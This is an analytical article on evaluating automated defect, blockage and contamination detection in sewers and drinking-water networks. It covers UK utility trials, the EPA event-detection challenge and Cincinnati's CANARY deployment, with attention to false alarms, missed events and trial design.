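A 40-metre pipe might have light surface damage along 10 metres and an open fracture 4 metres long. If the damage has a severity of 2 and the fracture 15, their scores are 10 × 2 = 20 and 4 × 15 = 60, and D is 80/40, or 2.0. If grade 2 runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and grade 4 starts at 1.5, the pipe gets grade 4 and a place in next year's repair budget.

If the software misses the fracture, D falls to 0.5 and the pipe gets grade 2. The repair money goes elsewhere, and in a city like Braunschweig, which must inspect its network every ten years, nobody may look at the pipe again for a decade. Groundwater washes soil in through the fracture and leaves a hole under the road, until the pipe and the road collapse. Unless someone rechecks the old video, it will appear from the records that a pipe in decent condition deteriorated unusually fast.

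Suppose instead that the pipe has no fracture, but the software mistakes a line of fine roots for one. The pipe gets grade 4, and a crew digs up the road and finds that it needed only root cutting. The excavation was unnecessary and delayed work on a pipe that really was broken. Human inspectors already make this kind of error. Caradot and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the pipes that inspectors put in the worst grade belonged in the best one.

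A falsely reported fracture is much easier to catch than a missed one, because an engineer can look at the flagged frame before ordering the dig, whereas nobody has a reason to open the video of a grade 2 pipe.

### Checking the software and the inspectors

A utility can estimate how many defects its inspectors miss by having a second inspector code a random sample of videos without seeing the first inspector's codes. If the first inspector finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the total number is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if each inspector finds 75 defects and 56 are the same, the total is about 100, so each has missed about a quarter.

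This estimate assumes that the coders' mistakes are independent. If both tend to overlook the same faint cracks, they will agree more often and the estimate will be too low. With 65 defects in common, it falls to 87. Software trained on inspectors' codes is likely to miss the same defects they do, so comparing it with one inspector can make both seem more accurate than they are. The sample therefore needs two human coders as well as the software.

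Utilities can also send inspectors the frames with uncertain scores, along with the software's three most likely codes for each. George and colleagues' results suggest that such a shortlist would usually contain the right code. But the utility first has to check how the scores compare with actual defect rates in its own footage, because a 50% score for a crack can correspond to a true chance of 4%. This check also misses errors the software makes with high confidence. If inspectors routinely overlooked a certain kind of fracture in the training images, the software may give it a score near zero, and the frame won't be sent to an inspector.

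Only an audit of pipes that the software marks as clean can catch those. The utility picks some of these pipes at random, mixes them with flagged ones so that the inspector cannot guess the software's result, and has the inspector watch each video in full. For comparison, Caradot and colleagues estimate that 1.3% of the pipes that human inspectors put in the best grade belonged in the worst. At that rate, Braunschweig, with about 45,000 pipes, would have nearly 300 dangerous pipes listed as good. An audit of 300 pipes that people had graded best would include about four dangerous ones, and the inspector would probably recognise three. If an audit of 300 pipes that the software marked as clean turned up ten, the utility would have good reason to have people watch the rest.

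## Sewer blockage alerts in England

A utility may inspect a sewer by camera only once every several years, but fat, grease and wet wipes can block it within weeks. Wessex Water, Yorkshire Water and South West Water have each tried software that checks readings from level sensors for early signs of a blockage. When a blockage forms downstream of a sensor, sewage backs up and the level rises. A crew can then clear the pipe, often with a jet of water, before anything spills.

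Many of these sensors are at combined sewer overflows, where a full sewer spills into a river or the sea instead of backing up into people's homes. The regulator permits these spills only during rain and snowmelt, according to the Environment Agency's *Fewer and shorter storm overflow spills in 2025, new monitoring data shows*. A blockage can cause a spill on a dry day, when there is no rainwater to dilute the sewage.

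### Why rain hides a blockage

An ordinary control-room alarm goes off when the level in a sewer passes a fixed height. Rain also raises the level, so one storm can set off hundreds of alarms at sewers that are working properly. But a half-blocked sewer may stay well below that height on a dry night.

Newer tools compare the sewer level at each sensor with a forecast for that sensor. Utility Week's *How Wessex Water harnessed AI to beat blockages* describes how StormHarvester, a Belfast company, did this in Bath. The company trained its software on past sewer levels and on rainfall records for squares 1.5 kilometres wide. Every 15 minutes, the software predicted each site's normal range for the next six hours, using the time of day, the day of the week, local rainfall, and river and borehole levels. It needed no hydraulic model (a simulation of the flow through every pipe), so setting it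 up took only three weeks.

StormHarvester's exact method is proprietary, but a simple rule of this kind would raise an alert when:

h(t) > ĥ(t) + k × σ(t)

Here h(t) is the measured level at time t, ĥ(t) is the expected level, σ(t) is the typical forecast error in that weather, and k sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose k is 3 and the site also has a fixed alarm at 60 centimetres. With invented levels, the rule would work like this:

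| | Dry morning | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected level | 20 cm | 80 cm |
| Typical forecast error | 3 cm | 15 cm |
| Software's alert level | 29 cm | 125 cm |
| Level with a partial blockage | 35 cm | 110 cm |

On the dry morning, the software detects the blockage but the fixed alarm does not. In heavy rain, the fixed alarm goes off even if the sewer is clear, while the software correctly issues no alert. But the software also issues no alert when a blockage has raised the level by 30 centimetres to 110 centimetres, because its forecasts in a storm are too uncertain to distinguish that rise from normal variation. It would need dry-weather readings from before or after the storm to detect this blockage.

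The Yorkshire tool also learns how each site responds to rain and daily habits. It then uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of a single cut-off, to assess whether the gap between expected and measured levels is large enough to matter.

### Bath, summer 2020

Wessex Water's trial ran from June to August 2020 on 98 existing sensors, 89 at overflows and the rest at pumping stations. In Utility Week, StormHarvester's managing director, Brian Moloney, reported that the software found over 60 early blockages and over 60 sensor or telemetry faults, and that 92% of alerts were "relevant and required". Fluid Handling's *AI successfully detects blockage formations for Wessex Water* gives the underlying counts as 138 alerts, of which 124 (90%) were genuine.

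The alerts counted as genuine include sensor faults, so the precision for blockages alone was only about 45%. That is still impressive for a problem this hard to see, and a company should want to know about broken sensors too. But a manager deciding how many sewer-clearing crews to employ needs the 45% figure, unless the alerts also indicate which kind of problem to expect.

The 97% cut in alarms was calculated by comparing two systems during the trial. The control room's existing system, which stayed on, produced about 4,500 alarms, or 49 a day, and StormHarvester's software produced 138. It is unclear whether all 4,500 came from the 98 sensors in the trial. Both accounts describe them as the Wessex control room's alarms, and Bath, where the trial took place, has about a tenth of the company's sewers. If the 4,500 covered the whole company, Bath's share might have been about 450, and the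 cut would be nearer 70%.

Moloney also reports that the software missed no blockage that led to a pollution incident. Wessex would have learned of such a miss if sewage had reached a stream and someone had noticed, as canoeists did in Oxford in 2016, but it might never have learned of a blockage that cleared by itself or spilled unseen. There were also very few relevant blockages. StormHarvester says at least two of those the software found would probably have caused significant pollution. If there were only two, a tool that catches half of all such blockages would have a one in four chance of catching both.

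Even those two outcomes are censored, because crews responded to the alerts and no one could observe what would have happened otherwise. The same problem affects the claim that the software found blockages up to eight weeks before they would have caused a failure. If a crew cleared the pipe in the first week, someone had to estimate when it would have failed.

Wessex had better evidence than it published. Knight (2021), the company's asset technology manager, writes in *AI product to be rolled out at scale following Intelligent Sewers challenge* that three companies took part in the trial and that there was enough rain to test their systems properly. After analysing the results and running a tender, Wessex signed contracts with StormHarvester for the whole sewer network. This choice counts in the product's favour because Wessex had compared all three on its own sewers. But Knight's post gives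 no results for the other two, so outsiders cannot tell how much better StormHarvester's was. The trial also took place in summer, so it doesn't show how well the product works in winter.

### Yorkshire's 21,300 days

Yorkshire Water tested a Siemens product, SIWA Blockage Predictor, at 70 sites. According to the University of Sheffield's *AI to help reduce flooding and river pollution across Yorkshire*, the researchers analysed 21,300 days of data. That is 58 years, so it must be the total for all the sites, an average of about ten months each. The test therefore covered more seasons than the one in Bath.

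The tool found nine in ten potential issues and gave up to two weeks' notice. The Sheffield researchers who measured this weren't independent, because they had developed the original tool with money from Yorkshire Water before Siemens turned it into a product. They had a reasonable way to identify misses, which was to compare the alerts with what the water company had observed at the sites, but this couldn't count problems that nobody observed. The university's announcements don't define a "potential issue" or give the number of them, and nine out of ten would be much weaker evidence than 90 out of 100.

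Yorkshire's comparison was tougher than Wessex's because the company already had a statistical method for predicting pollution. The new tool found three times as many problems as that method, with half the false alarms. According to a footnote in the University of Sheffield's *Yorkshire partnership at the heart of innovative AI pollution prevention solution*, the reduction in false alarms would be over 95% compared with fixed-threshold alarms. That is close to the 97% from Bath, where the baseline was also conventional alarms.

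These figures imply that Yorkshire's older method already raised less than a tenth as many false alarms as fixed thresholds did. A company that still uses fixed thresholds could get most of the reduction in false alarms from a fairly basic method. But the older method found only about three problems in ten, so the new tool's main advantage is that it finds more of them.

The new tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is still unknown. If the old method produced 30 correct alerts and 120 false ones, the new tool would produce 90 correct and 60 false, a precision of 60%. If the old method instead produced 1,470 false alerts, the new tool's precision would be only 11%. Yorkshire Water nevertheless decided to extend the tool to more than 2,000 overflows.

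### South West Water's 200 incidents

South West Water applies AI to readings from 12,000 sensors, and its head of environmental performance, Helen Dobby, told the BBC that "around 200 pollutions have been prevented". This is the company's own estimate. The BBC report does not include a false-alarm rate, a count of misses, or a comparison with an older system or with sewers that lacked the software.

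Nobody can count prevented incidents directly. The usual approach would be to add up, over every blockage that a crew cleared, the chance that it would have caused pollution if left alone:

Incidents prevented = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Dobby also said that the trial had found up to 100 blockages. If each blockage can cause only one incident, clearing 100 of them prevents at most 100 incidents. The mismatch with the incident figure may have an innocent explanation. The software could have caught other faults, such as failed pumps, the company might expect one blockage to cause several spills, or the two figures may cover different periods.

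The estimated number of prevented incidents depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. In Bath, StormHarvester judged that at least two of just over 60 blockages, or about 3%, would probably have caused significant pollution. At that rate, South West Water's 100 blockages would represent about three prevented incidents. This is probably too low, because the Bath rate is a minimum and may exclude minor spills. The estimate could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to 200, and it depends more on the assumptions than on the software's performance.

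### The danger of muting alarms

In Bath the software could mute an alarm when it had predicted the high sewer level from rainfall. This muting is the main attraction for a control room and also the main risk. An unnecessary alert wastes a visit, but if the software mutes an alarm at a blocked sewer, nobody may go there until sewage spills out.

The software can mistake the effects of a blockage for rain or normal flow in several ways. If a forecast storm misses the catchment, a rise caused by a blockage may look like the expected runoff. If a sewer was half blocked during the months used for training, the software will have learned a raised level as normal. A slowly growing blockage could also become part of the expected level if the company keeps retraining the software on recent readings. Sometimes rain does explain the high level but the alarm still matters, because rainwater and sewage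 will flood a basement whether or not the software predicted the level.

Leaving every alarm on is also unsafe, because staff overwhelmed by false alarms may miss a real one. This is one possible explanation for the Surbiton spill. A sensible compromise is to keep a separate alarm that the software cannot mute, set just below the level at which the sewer would flood someone's property. The control room should also be able to see which alarms the software has muted and why.

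The alarms that the software mutes need an audit. If the Bath figures are right, it would have removed about 4,360 alarms in three months. If staff checked 300 of these at random and found no blockages, they could be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for lead pipes, that fewer than about 44 of the 4,360 were for real blockages. Sampling storms and sites would be better than sampling single alarms, because one storm can set off the same alarm repeatedly.

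Most checks would not need a visit. A clear sewer should return to its usual dry-weather level after the rain has drained away, so staff could send a crew only to sewers that did not. This works only if the usual level was recorded when the pipe was known to be clear.

### What happened to pollution

Recorded incidents rose in 2024, though one might hope to see a fall if the tools prevent hundreds of them. The Environment Agency grades incidents from category 1 (major) to category 4 (no impact), and its published totals cover the first three categories. Its *New report finds systemic water company failure and underperformance* gives 2,801 incidents for England's nine water and sewerage companies in 2024, up from 2,174 in 2023. Serious incidents (categories 1 and 2) rose from 47 to 75.

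The three companies with blockage software had very different pollution records in 2024. Wessex had no serious incidents, according to The Water Report, although its overall environmental rating fell from four stars to two. South West Water had 189 incidents, four of them serious, according to the Environment Agency's *Environmental Performance Assessment report 2024*. Its total was five lower than in 2023. Yorkshire Water had 13 serious incidents, one of the three highest totals in the country.

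The agency published its 2025 results on 29 October 2026. England had six category 1 incidents, according to the environment department's release *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (Defra, 2026). *Thames Water* (Dillon, 2026), a post by a local MP, reports that the company had 464 incidents, the most of any company, and that 24 of them were serious, down from 33 the year before. *Yorkshire Water Sinks To One-star Environmental Rating* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Yorkshire again had 13 serious incidents and dropped from two stars to one.

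South West Water also dropped to one star, although it had earlier announced that its incidents in the first half of 2025 were less than half those in the same months of 2024. Both can be true because the rating also covers matters such as permit compliance and sludge disposal. The company was making other changes at the same time, including more frequent readings from its overflow monitors, so the fall in incidents doesn't show what the AI contributed.

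The Environment Agency counts storm-overflow spills separately from pollution incidents. It recorded 291,492 spills in 2025, 35% fewer than in 2024, and their total duration fell by 48%. A spill during heavy rain can be legal and need not count as a pollution incident, which is why there are over 100 times as many spills as incidents. The 35% fall is weak evidence that blockage alerts work, because the agency attributes much of it to an unusually dry 2025 after a very wet 2024.

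### Why the totals settle nothing

Weather affects pollution incidents as well as legal spills, so the software could seem to have made a company's record worse if the company introduced it in 2024, a wet year, or better if it did so in 2025. Comparing companies in the same year helps only a little, because rainfall, soil and sewer age vary across England.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. The Environment Agency carried out over 4,600 inspections of water companies in 2024/25 and planned 10,000 for the following year (*Our response to media coverage on incident attendance*, 2025). It was also attending more minor incidents. In July 2025 the agency blamed the 2024 results on underinvestment, poor maintenance and climate change. According to a statement from the charity The Rivers Trust, *Rise in serious pollution incidents shows once again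 why rivers need regulators* (Duncan, 2025), by November the agency was attributing the 60% rise in serious incidents to more inspections, not worse performance. If that explanation is right, much of the increase was pollution that would previously have gone unrecorded.

The Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) notes that companies supply part of the data themselves. In November 2026 the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, called for "sufficient verification" of such data in *Reforming the water sector* (2026). The total for a past year can also change. Surfers Against Sewage's *Keeping the spotlight on an industry down the toilet* says the campaign group had earlier obtained a figure of 2,487 incidents for 2024, which is 314 below the published one. That gap is half the increase from 2023.

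Better monitoring could make a good tool look worse than it is. If alerts send crews to overflows more often, the crews will find some spills that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and an honest company will report them.

Incident counts can also change by chance. A count of around 190 can easily vary by about 14 from year to year without any real change, so South West Water's fall of five means very little. A company that averages two serious incidents a year will have none about one year in seven. Northumbrian Water also had none in 2024. The software also targets only some causes of pollution. Pipes that carry sewage uphill under pressure accounted for a fifth of the serious incidents in 2024, and a tool that looks for blockages in ordinary sewers may not help when a pressurised pipe bursts.

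For these reasons, neither Yorkshire's poor record nor the absence of serious incidents at Wessex shows whether that company's tool worked.

### A rollout that could measure the effect

Connecting thousands of sensors takes time, so some areas have to wait for alerts. If a company chooses the order at random, it can compare areas that have alerts with areas still waiting, in the same months and under the same inspectors. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

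Suppose a company divides its network into 60 areas and randomly assigns them to six groups of ten. For the first three months, the software runs everywhere but records its alerts without showing them to the control room. The old alarms stay on. The company then switches on alerts for one more group every three months, so after 18 months every group has them.

The silent periods provide evidence that the existing trials lack. The software records alerts but hides them, so ordinary maintenance continues and the company can later see whether each sewer spilled, blocked completely or returned to normal. It can use these outcomes to measure the probability that a blockage causes pollution, which South West Water otherwise has to assume. Crews would also need to inspect a random sample of sites without alerts, because otherwise the company would learn only about missed blockages that somebody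 happened to notice.

It would be wrong to withhold an alert about a sewer blocking beside a bathing beach just to collect data. An engineer outside the trial team could review the hidden alerts each day and release any about blockages that threatened serious harm, under rules written in advance. The analysts would keep those areas in their original groups, so the released alerts would make the software's effect look slightly smaller than it is, but this bias is acceptable.

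The main outcome should be pollution incidents caused by blockages, judged by someone who doesn't know which areas had alerts. Analysts could then fit a model such as:

log λᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + d × xᵢₜ

Here λᵢₜ is the expected number of incidents in area i in month t. The term aᵢ allows for areas that always have more incidents, and bₜ allows for monthly changes that affect the whole company, such as wet weather or a burst of inspections. The value of xᵢₜ is 1 when the area has alerts and 0 when it doesn't, so d measures the software's effect. If d is −0.69, the alerts halve the expected number of incidents. The analysts should also add local rainfall, since storms can hit one side of a county and miss the other.

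A single company could detect a large effect this way. Suppose it would normally have 150 blockage incidents over 18 months, and alerts were on for about half that time. It would expect about 75 incidents while alerts were off. If the software halved the rate, there would be about 37 while they were on, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A 10% reduction would leave 67 or 68, which the company could not distinguish from chance, so several companies would have to pool their results. Serious incidents are too rare for one company to study.

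The effect South West Water claims is large enough to test. If the 200 incidents it says it prevented were spread over the two years of its trial, it would have had roughly 290 incidents a year without the software instead of about 190, a reduction of about a third. The company has already connected its sensors, but it could introduce the next major version of the software in random order, as could Wessex and Yorkshire. This would measure only the improvement over the current version. A company that has yet to buy such a tool could measure its whole effect by introducing it the same way.

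## Contamination alarms tested by the US Environmental Protection Agency

Wessex Water tried three blockage detectors on its own sewers but published no comparison of them, whereas EPA published one for programs that detect contamination in drinking water. It ran five of these programs on readings from American utilities and reported how each one did at each site. The test is dated, since work began in 2008 and most of the developers had already changed their products by the time EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013) came out. It is still worth studying because it counted missed events and false alarms together, and because Cincinnati ran one of the five programs live for over two years.

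### From a chlorine reading to an alarm

No single sensor can detect every contaminant, so utilities measure ordinary properties of the water that many contaminants change. Water usually contains chlorine as a disinfectant, and many substances use it up, which lowers the chlorine reading. Organic substances raise total organic carbon (TOC), and dissolved salts raise conductivity, the water's ability to carry an electric current. Stations commonly measure pH and cloudiness too, and some measure oxidation-reduction potential (ORP), which largely follows the chlorine level.

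Each station sends new readings every few minutes, too many for anyone to watch. Event-detection software compares these readings with a forecast, as the sewer tools do. One of the best-known programs is CANARY, which Sandia National Laboratories developed with EPA. It predicts the next value of each signal and measures the difference between the prediction and the reading. According to *An open-source workflow for identifying hydrodynamic water quality events in rivers*, CANARY raises an alarm only if at least one signal stays away from its baseline for a required time, so an air bubble that briefly disturbs a sensor should not trigger one.

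If a reading strays outside its expected range one time in ten by chance, two or more of 12 independent readings will stray about a third of the time, but eight or more will stray only about three times in a million. Eight out of 12 is therefore strong evidence that something has changed, though it could be the sensor rather than the water.

The software turns this evidence into a score. In an EPA example, the alarm threshold was 1. A small dip in chlorine at 1.20 in the morning raised the score, but not enough to trigger an alarm. A simulated contamination that began at 9.00 pushed the score over the threshold at 9.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the harmless dip would also have triggered an alarm.

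### Five products and 576 simulated contaminations

Sixteen teams registered for the challenge. Eight soon withdrew because they lacked the time, wanted payment or would not hand over their software. Three more left after seeing their poor results at one station, so the remaining five may make the field look better than it was. The five tools were CANARY, OptiEDS (by the engineer Elad Salomons), ana::tool (s::can), BlueBox (Whitewater Security) and Event Monitor (Hach). EPA had a stake in the result because it co-developed CANARY, but it declined to name a winner.

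Four utilities supplied a year of readings from six monitoring stations. The developers received the first three months for training and chose their settings without knowing what kinds of events to expect. They then submitted the finished software, and the agency's team ran it with those settings fixed on the remaining months, 1,568 days across the stations. This is strict temporal validation, since the developers never handled the test data.

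Nobody had poisoned the water during that year, as far as anyone knew, so the team added simulated contamination to the real readings. It used laboratory measurements of how six contaminants change the water. For one of them, at concentration X, the changes were:

chlorine: −0.25 × X
TOC: +0.34 × X

At the higher of two peak concentrations, X was 4.2, so chlorine fell by about 1.05 milligrams per litre and TOC rose by about 1.43. At the lower peak, X was 2 and the changes were less than half as large. Combining six contaminants, two peak concentrations, two shapes of contamination wave and four start times gave 96 events per station, or 576 in all.

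The team also searched the original readings for real anomalies and found 13, such as an unexplained spike in organic carbon. Its criteria were strict, so it probably missed others, and some of the alarms it counted as false would have interested the utility.

### What the products detected

| Product | Stations | Events detected | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 70% | 0.92 |
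| OptiEDS | 6 | 70% | 1.19 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 45% | 0.12 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 80% | 0.35 |
| Event Monitor | 3 | 77% | 2.41 |

The products covered different stations, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. Event Monitor ran at stations D, F and G. Station F was by far the hardest of the six, and BlueBox and ana::tool have no results for it.

Four products were all tested on stations A, B and E. Across those three stations combined, CANARY detected 61% of events with 0.16 false alarms per station per day, OptiEDS 72% with 0.40, ana::tool 46% with 0.12 and BlueBox 80% with 0.35. Using the same stations makes the results easier to compare, but the products were still tuned differently. The makers of ana::tool seem to have aimed for few alarms. Hach aimed to detect as much as possible, arguing that it was unsafe to teach the software to ignore real changes in the water without an operator's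 advice.

A utility can adjust the alarm threshold, and the results at station D show how it might choose a setting. At one setting, the ana::tool software detected 42% of events and raised 0.97 false alarms a week. Lowering the threshold one step increased detection to 53% and false alarms to 1.1 a week. That gain of 11 percentage points looks worthwhile, since it added only one false alarm every 54 days. The next step raised detection by only 5 points and added a false alarm about every 13 days.

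CANARY's threshold made much less difference to detection. At station G, raising it from the lowest plotted setting to the highest cut false alarms from 200 to 84 and lost only two of 85 detections. CANARY's score stays near 0 and then jumps to nearly 1, so few events score in between. The developers had sensibly chosen high thresholds at most stations. To reduce false alarms much further, a utility would have to change other settings.

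The detection rates also depend on the contaminant concentrations the team chose. It started from doses that would kill 10% and 90% of the people exposed, then adjusted them by eye until one produced a subtle change and the other an obvious one. Across all the products, alarms caught 83% of the high-concentration events and 55% of the low-concentration ones. Other concentrations would have given different rates, so CANARY's 70% is not its chance of detecting a real poisoning.

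The software detected 1,449 of 2,112 simulated events (69%) but only 16 of 51 real ones (31%), counting each event once for every product tested on it. OptiEDS did best on the real anomalies, detecting eight of 13. The real anomalies were generally shorter than the simulated events, and there were too few to support firm conclusions. But the simulations may have been unrealistically regular, since every affected reading changed in exact proportion to the contaminant concentration.

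### Why results changed from site to site

CANARY detected 72% of the events at station A and 38% at station B, while OptiEDS detected 36% at A and 94% at B. A utility that compared the two tools at only one station could therefore have chosen the one that detected fewer events at the other.

The CANARY team said its result at station B was poor because it had spent less effort on the settings for stations B and E. Readings at B came every 20 minutes, and the team thought that utilities sampling less often than every five minutes were "not that concerned about water security". Less effort can't be the full explanation, because CANARY detected 73% of the events at E.

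Even at a single station with fixed settings, results depended heavily on when the contamination arrived. At one start time at station D, ana::tool detected all the simulated events and CANARY detected none. At another, CANARY detected 96% and ana::tool 13%. Each station had only four start times, so choosing a different four could have changed the averages considerably.

EPA advises utilities to try a product on data from one or two of their own stations before buying it. The results at station D suggest that the trial should also include contamination events starting at dozens of different times, including busy mornings, quiet nights and moments when pumps switch on.

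The counting method may also have inflated some detection rates. An event counted as detected if any alarm began during it, even one with an unrelated cause. At station F, Event Monitor raised 4.43 false alarms a day. If these came at random, one would begin by coincidence during about 14% of the shorter simulated events and 30% of the longer ones. Station F had the highest detection rate of the six stations, at 82%, but some of those detections were probably coincidences. At station A, CANARY raised a false alarm only about once a week, so coincidences would have mattered much less.

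### What set off the false alarms

The five products raised 5,687 false alarms, which EPA calls invalid alerts. Normal changes in the water caused 70% of them, sensor problems 22% and communication failures 4%. The other 4% had no clear cause. Station F produced two-thirds of the false alarms. At the other stations, normal changes caused 46%, sensor problems 38% and communication failures 4%, while 11% had no clear cause.

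When a pump starts or a valve opens during normal operation, a monitoring station may suddenly switch from treatment plant water to older reservoir water, which has less chlorine and a different conductivity. The utilities supplied pump and valve records to help the software recognise such changes. At station A, changes in the records closely matched changes in water quality. At station F, which stood under an elevated tank, only some pump changes altered the water. Often the water changed 30 to 60 minutes before the pumps did, and the team could not explain why.

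At station B, sensors caused 74% of the false alarms. The utility was only testing the equipment, received no live alerts and did not maintain the sensors carefully. A faulty reading in an alarm system wastes time, but it can do more damage where software controls equipment directly.

The agency deliberately made the test difficult by asking for sites with complex water quality. It expected stable sites to be "boring", and later regretted not including some. It also ran the products offline, which removed functions that some of them relied on. Three products normally learn from operators who mark alarms as true or false, but they received no such feedback in the test.

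The three months of training data left out most of the year. At station G, chlorine and conductivity patterns in April were very different from those in November. The training data looked more like November, so the short chlorine dips of spring probably caused false alarms. The developers in the challenge could not retrain or adjust their software as the seasons changed, as a utility could.

For these reasons, EPA considers the results likely to be a worst case. That seems fair for the false alarms but less convincing for detection, given the tidy simulations and the lucky coincidences. The project team had feared that the software would prove useless, but at every station except F, at least one product could detect more than half the events with less than one false alarm a week.

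### How many alarms can staff check?

Station F gave CANARY 1,146 of its 1,447 false alarms. Leaving that station out, the rate is:

(1,447 − 1,146) / (1,568 − 322) = 301 / 1,246 ≈ 0.24 per station per day

At 0.24 false alarms per station per day, a city with 15 such stations would get about 1,300 a year, or between three and four a day. At the average rate with F included, it would get about 5,000 a year.

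In the challenge, 22% of CANARY's alarms were correct, but only because the team had added 576 simulated contaminations to about four years of station data. EPA warns against applying that percentage anywhere else. If real contamination reached the network once a year and CANARY detected it, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be for contamination.

The work depends on how long each check takes, which was recorded in Cincinnati. Greater Cincinnati Water Works installed 15 monitoring stations in its distribution network and two at treatment plants as the first pilot in a federal programme against deliberate contamination. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluates the period from January 2008 to June 2010, when CANARY analysed 69 data streams from the 15 network stations.

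In Cincinnati, alarms appeared on a dedicated control-room screen that operators watched day and night. The operator called a water-quality chemist, who led the investigation. Staff checked whether the treatment plant had changed something, whether pumps or reservoirs had switched, and whether crews were repairing a main. They also checked the station's maintenance log and, if necessary, sent a technician to inspect the station. If they found no harmless explanation, they treated contamination as possible and passed the case to an emergency manager.

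Staff completed most investigations without leaving their desks. Over 12 months of live monitoring, they investigated 220 alarms in 25.9 hours, or about seven minutes each. At that speed, 1,300 alarms would take about 155 hours a year, or three hours a week. Full investigations, which included a site visit, took between 118 and 191 minutes in drills. In the first drill, the operator called the chemist within three minutes, the chemist judged the alarm valid after 25 minutes, and the technician reported from the station after almost two hours. If every false alarm needed a full investigation, 1,300 of them would take more than 2,500 hours, a full-time job for at least one person.

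The larger risk is probably the cry-wolf effect. Utilities told the agency that they had become desensitised to stations with frequent false alarms.

### Cincinnati's 1,977 alarms

CANARY raised 1,977 live alarms during the evaluation. Of these, 61 (3%) reflected a real change in the water, and none was for contamination. The causes of the real changes included main breaks, treatment changes and unusual pumping. Faults in CANARY and its settings caused 32% of all the alarms, normal changes in the water 31%, station hardware 18% and communications 13%. One bug made CANARY raise repeated alarms until someone restarted its analysis of the station.

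The monthly number of alarms fell from 154 in the first month to 19 in the last, although one month had 203. Some months had few alarms only because CANARY was switched off, and the monitoring system as a whole was unavailable for 18% of the evaluation. The agency therefore ran all the stored readings through the final version of CANARY. This produced 809 alarms, an average of 28 a month overall and 15 a month over the last six months.

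That exercise could make the final settings look better than they were, because staff had developed them partly from the same readings. The later alarm counts are better evidence. By the time the evaluation appeared in 2014, the utility was typically getting eight to ten alarms a month. The challenge rate works out at about 110 a month for 15 stations, which is much closer to Cincinnati's first month than to its later experience, after years of tuning.

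Much of the tuning was simple. At first, CANARY could react to a chlorine change of 0.01 milligrams per litre, the figure specified by the sensor's manufacturer. Utility staff knew that the sensors' readings drifted by more than that, so they raised the minimum to 0.1. They also muted alarms just after a sensor had been calibrated and gave CANARY live pump data at some sites. In 2009, a software installation accidentally undid the sensitivity settings, which then had to be restored. A utility needs a record of such settings, because if they are wrong, control room staff may notice only that alarms have become more or less frequent.

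When the agency reran the old data with the final settings, false alarms fell from 1,916 to 770, but correct alarms also fell, from 61 to 39. At one station, however, a later set of changes halved the false alarms and raised the number of simulated incidents detected from none to four out of 12.

Removing unreliable sensors also made some contamination undetectable. TOC instruments caused so many false alarms that staff dropped their readings from the analysis at eight stations in November 2008. Station A in Cincinnati (unrelated to station A in the challenge) had neither a working TOC sensor nor an ORP sensor. In a computer simulation, CANARY raised alarms there for only 16% of the contaminations that reached it, compared with at least 61% at stations with all their sensors. Station A's water quality also varied widely, but four of the simulated contaminants affected only TOC, so no sensor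 there could have detected them.

Reviewers of the real readings found 49 periods of unusual water quality, and CANARY with its final settings had detected 34 of them (69%). It detected both main breaks and all four cases of pipe work, events that tend to cause sudden changes. But the reviewers relied on the same sensors, so a change too slight for them to see would not have counted as a miss.

The simulation could also count contamination that never reached a sensor. It covered 2,015 incidents across the city, and a detectable amount of contaminant reached a monitoring station in only 737. CANARY detected 643 of those, which is 87% of the incidents it could have detected but 32% of all incidents. Most of the others stayed in small, isolated parts of the network, so they would have harmed fewer people. Among detected incidents, the median time from injection to the first alarm was 5.8 hours,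 mostly because the water had to travel to a station, so faster software would not shorten the delay much.

Cincinnati's staff immediately treated contamination as possible if two connected stations raised valid alarms. This can filter out errors, but two alarms close together are weak evidence by themselves. Among the 809 alarms, the agency found 214 groups of alarms that different stations had raised within 24 hours of each other. Only four groups came from a single real change in the water. In 169 of the 214, water could not have flowed between the stations, so staff with a map of the network could easily dismiss them.

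### Testing many sensors at once

The more readings a utility checks separately, the more often one of them will stray by chance. If each of s independent sensors has a false-alarm probability of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ˢ

If each of Cincinnati's 69 data streams has a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check, and the streams are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 97%. Dividing the 5% among the streams, a method called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall chance down. But readings from sensors in the same network often change together, and the correction then makes the system less sensitive than it needs to be, according to *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025).

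The framework instead uses Hotelling's T², which measures how unusual a whole set of readings is, given how they normally vary together. For two readings x and y, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ:

T² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If chlorine and ORP have a correlation of 0.9, T² is about 4.2 when both fall by two standard deviations, which is below the usual 5% cut-off of about 6. When one falls and the other rises by the same amount, T² is 80, and the method would rightly treat this as very unusual. But one contaminant in EPA's challenge lowered chlorine and ORP together, so a small dose of it could pass as ordinary variation. The 2025 study tested the method on simulated pressure and flow readings, mainly to detect leaks, and a water-quality version would need its own test.

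Other recent research relies on simulation, as the leak tests in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* did. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) provides a partly real, partly simulated dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) addresses a problem exposed by the challenge: normal water quality changes after the software has learned it.

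### Scores that reward random alarms

Researchers often give an anomaly detector a single F1 score, and for years they commonly calculated it after "point adjustment", which counts a whole event as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) includes an example in which a detector flags only one of an event's seven time steps but has 100% recall after point adjustment.

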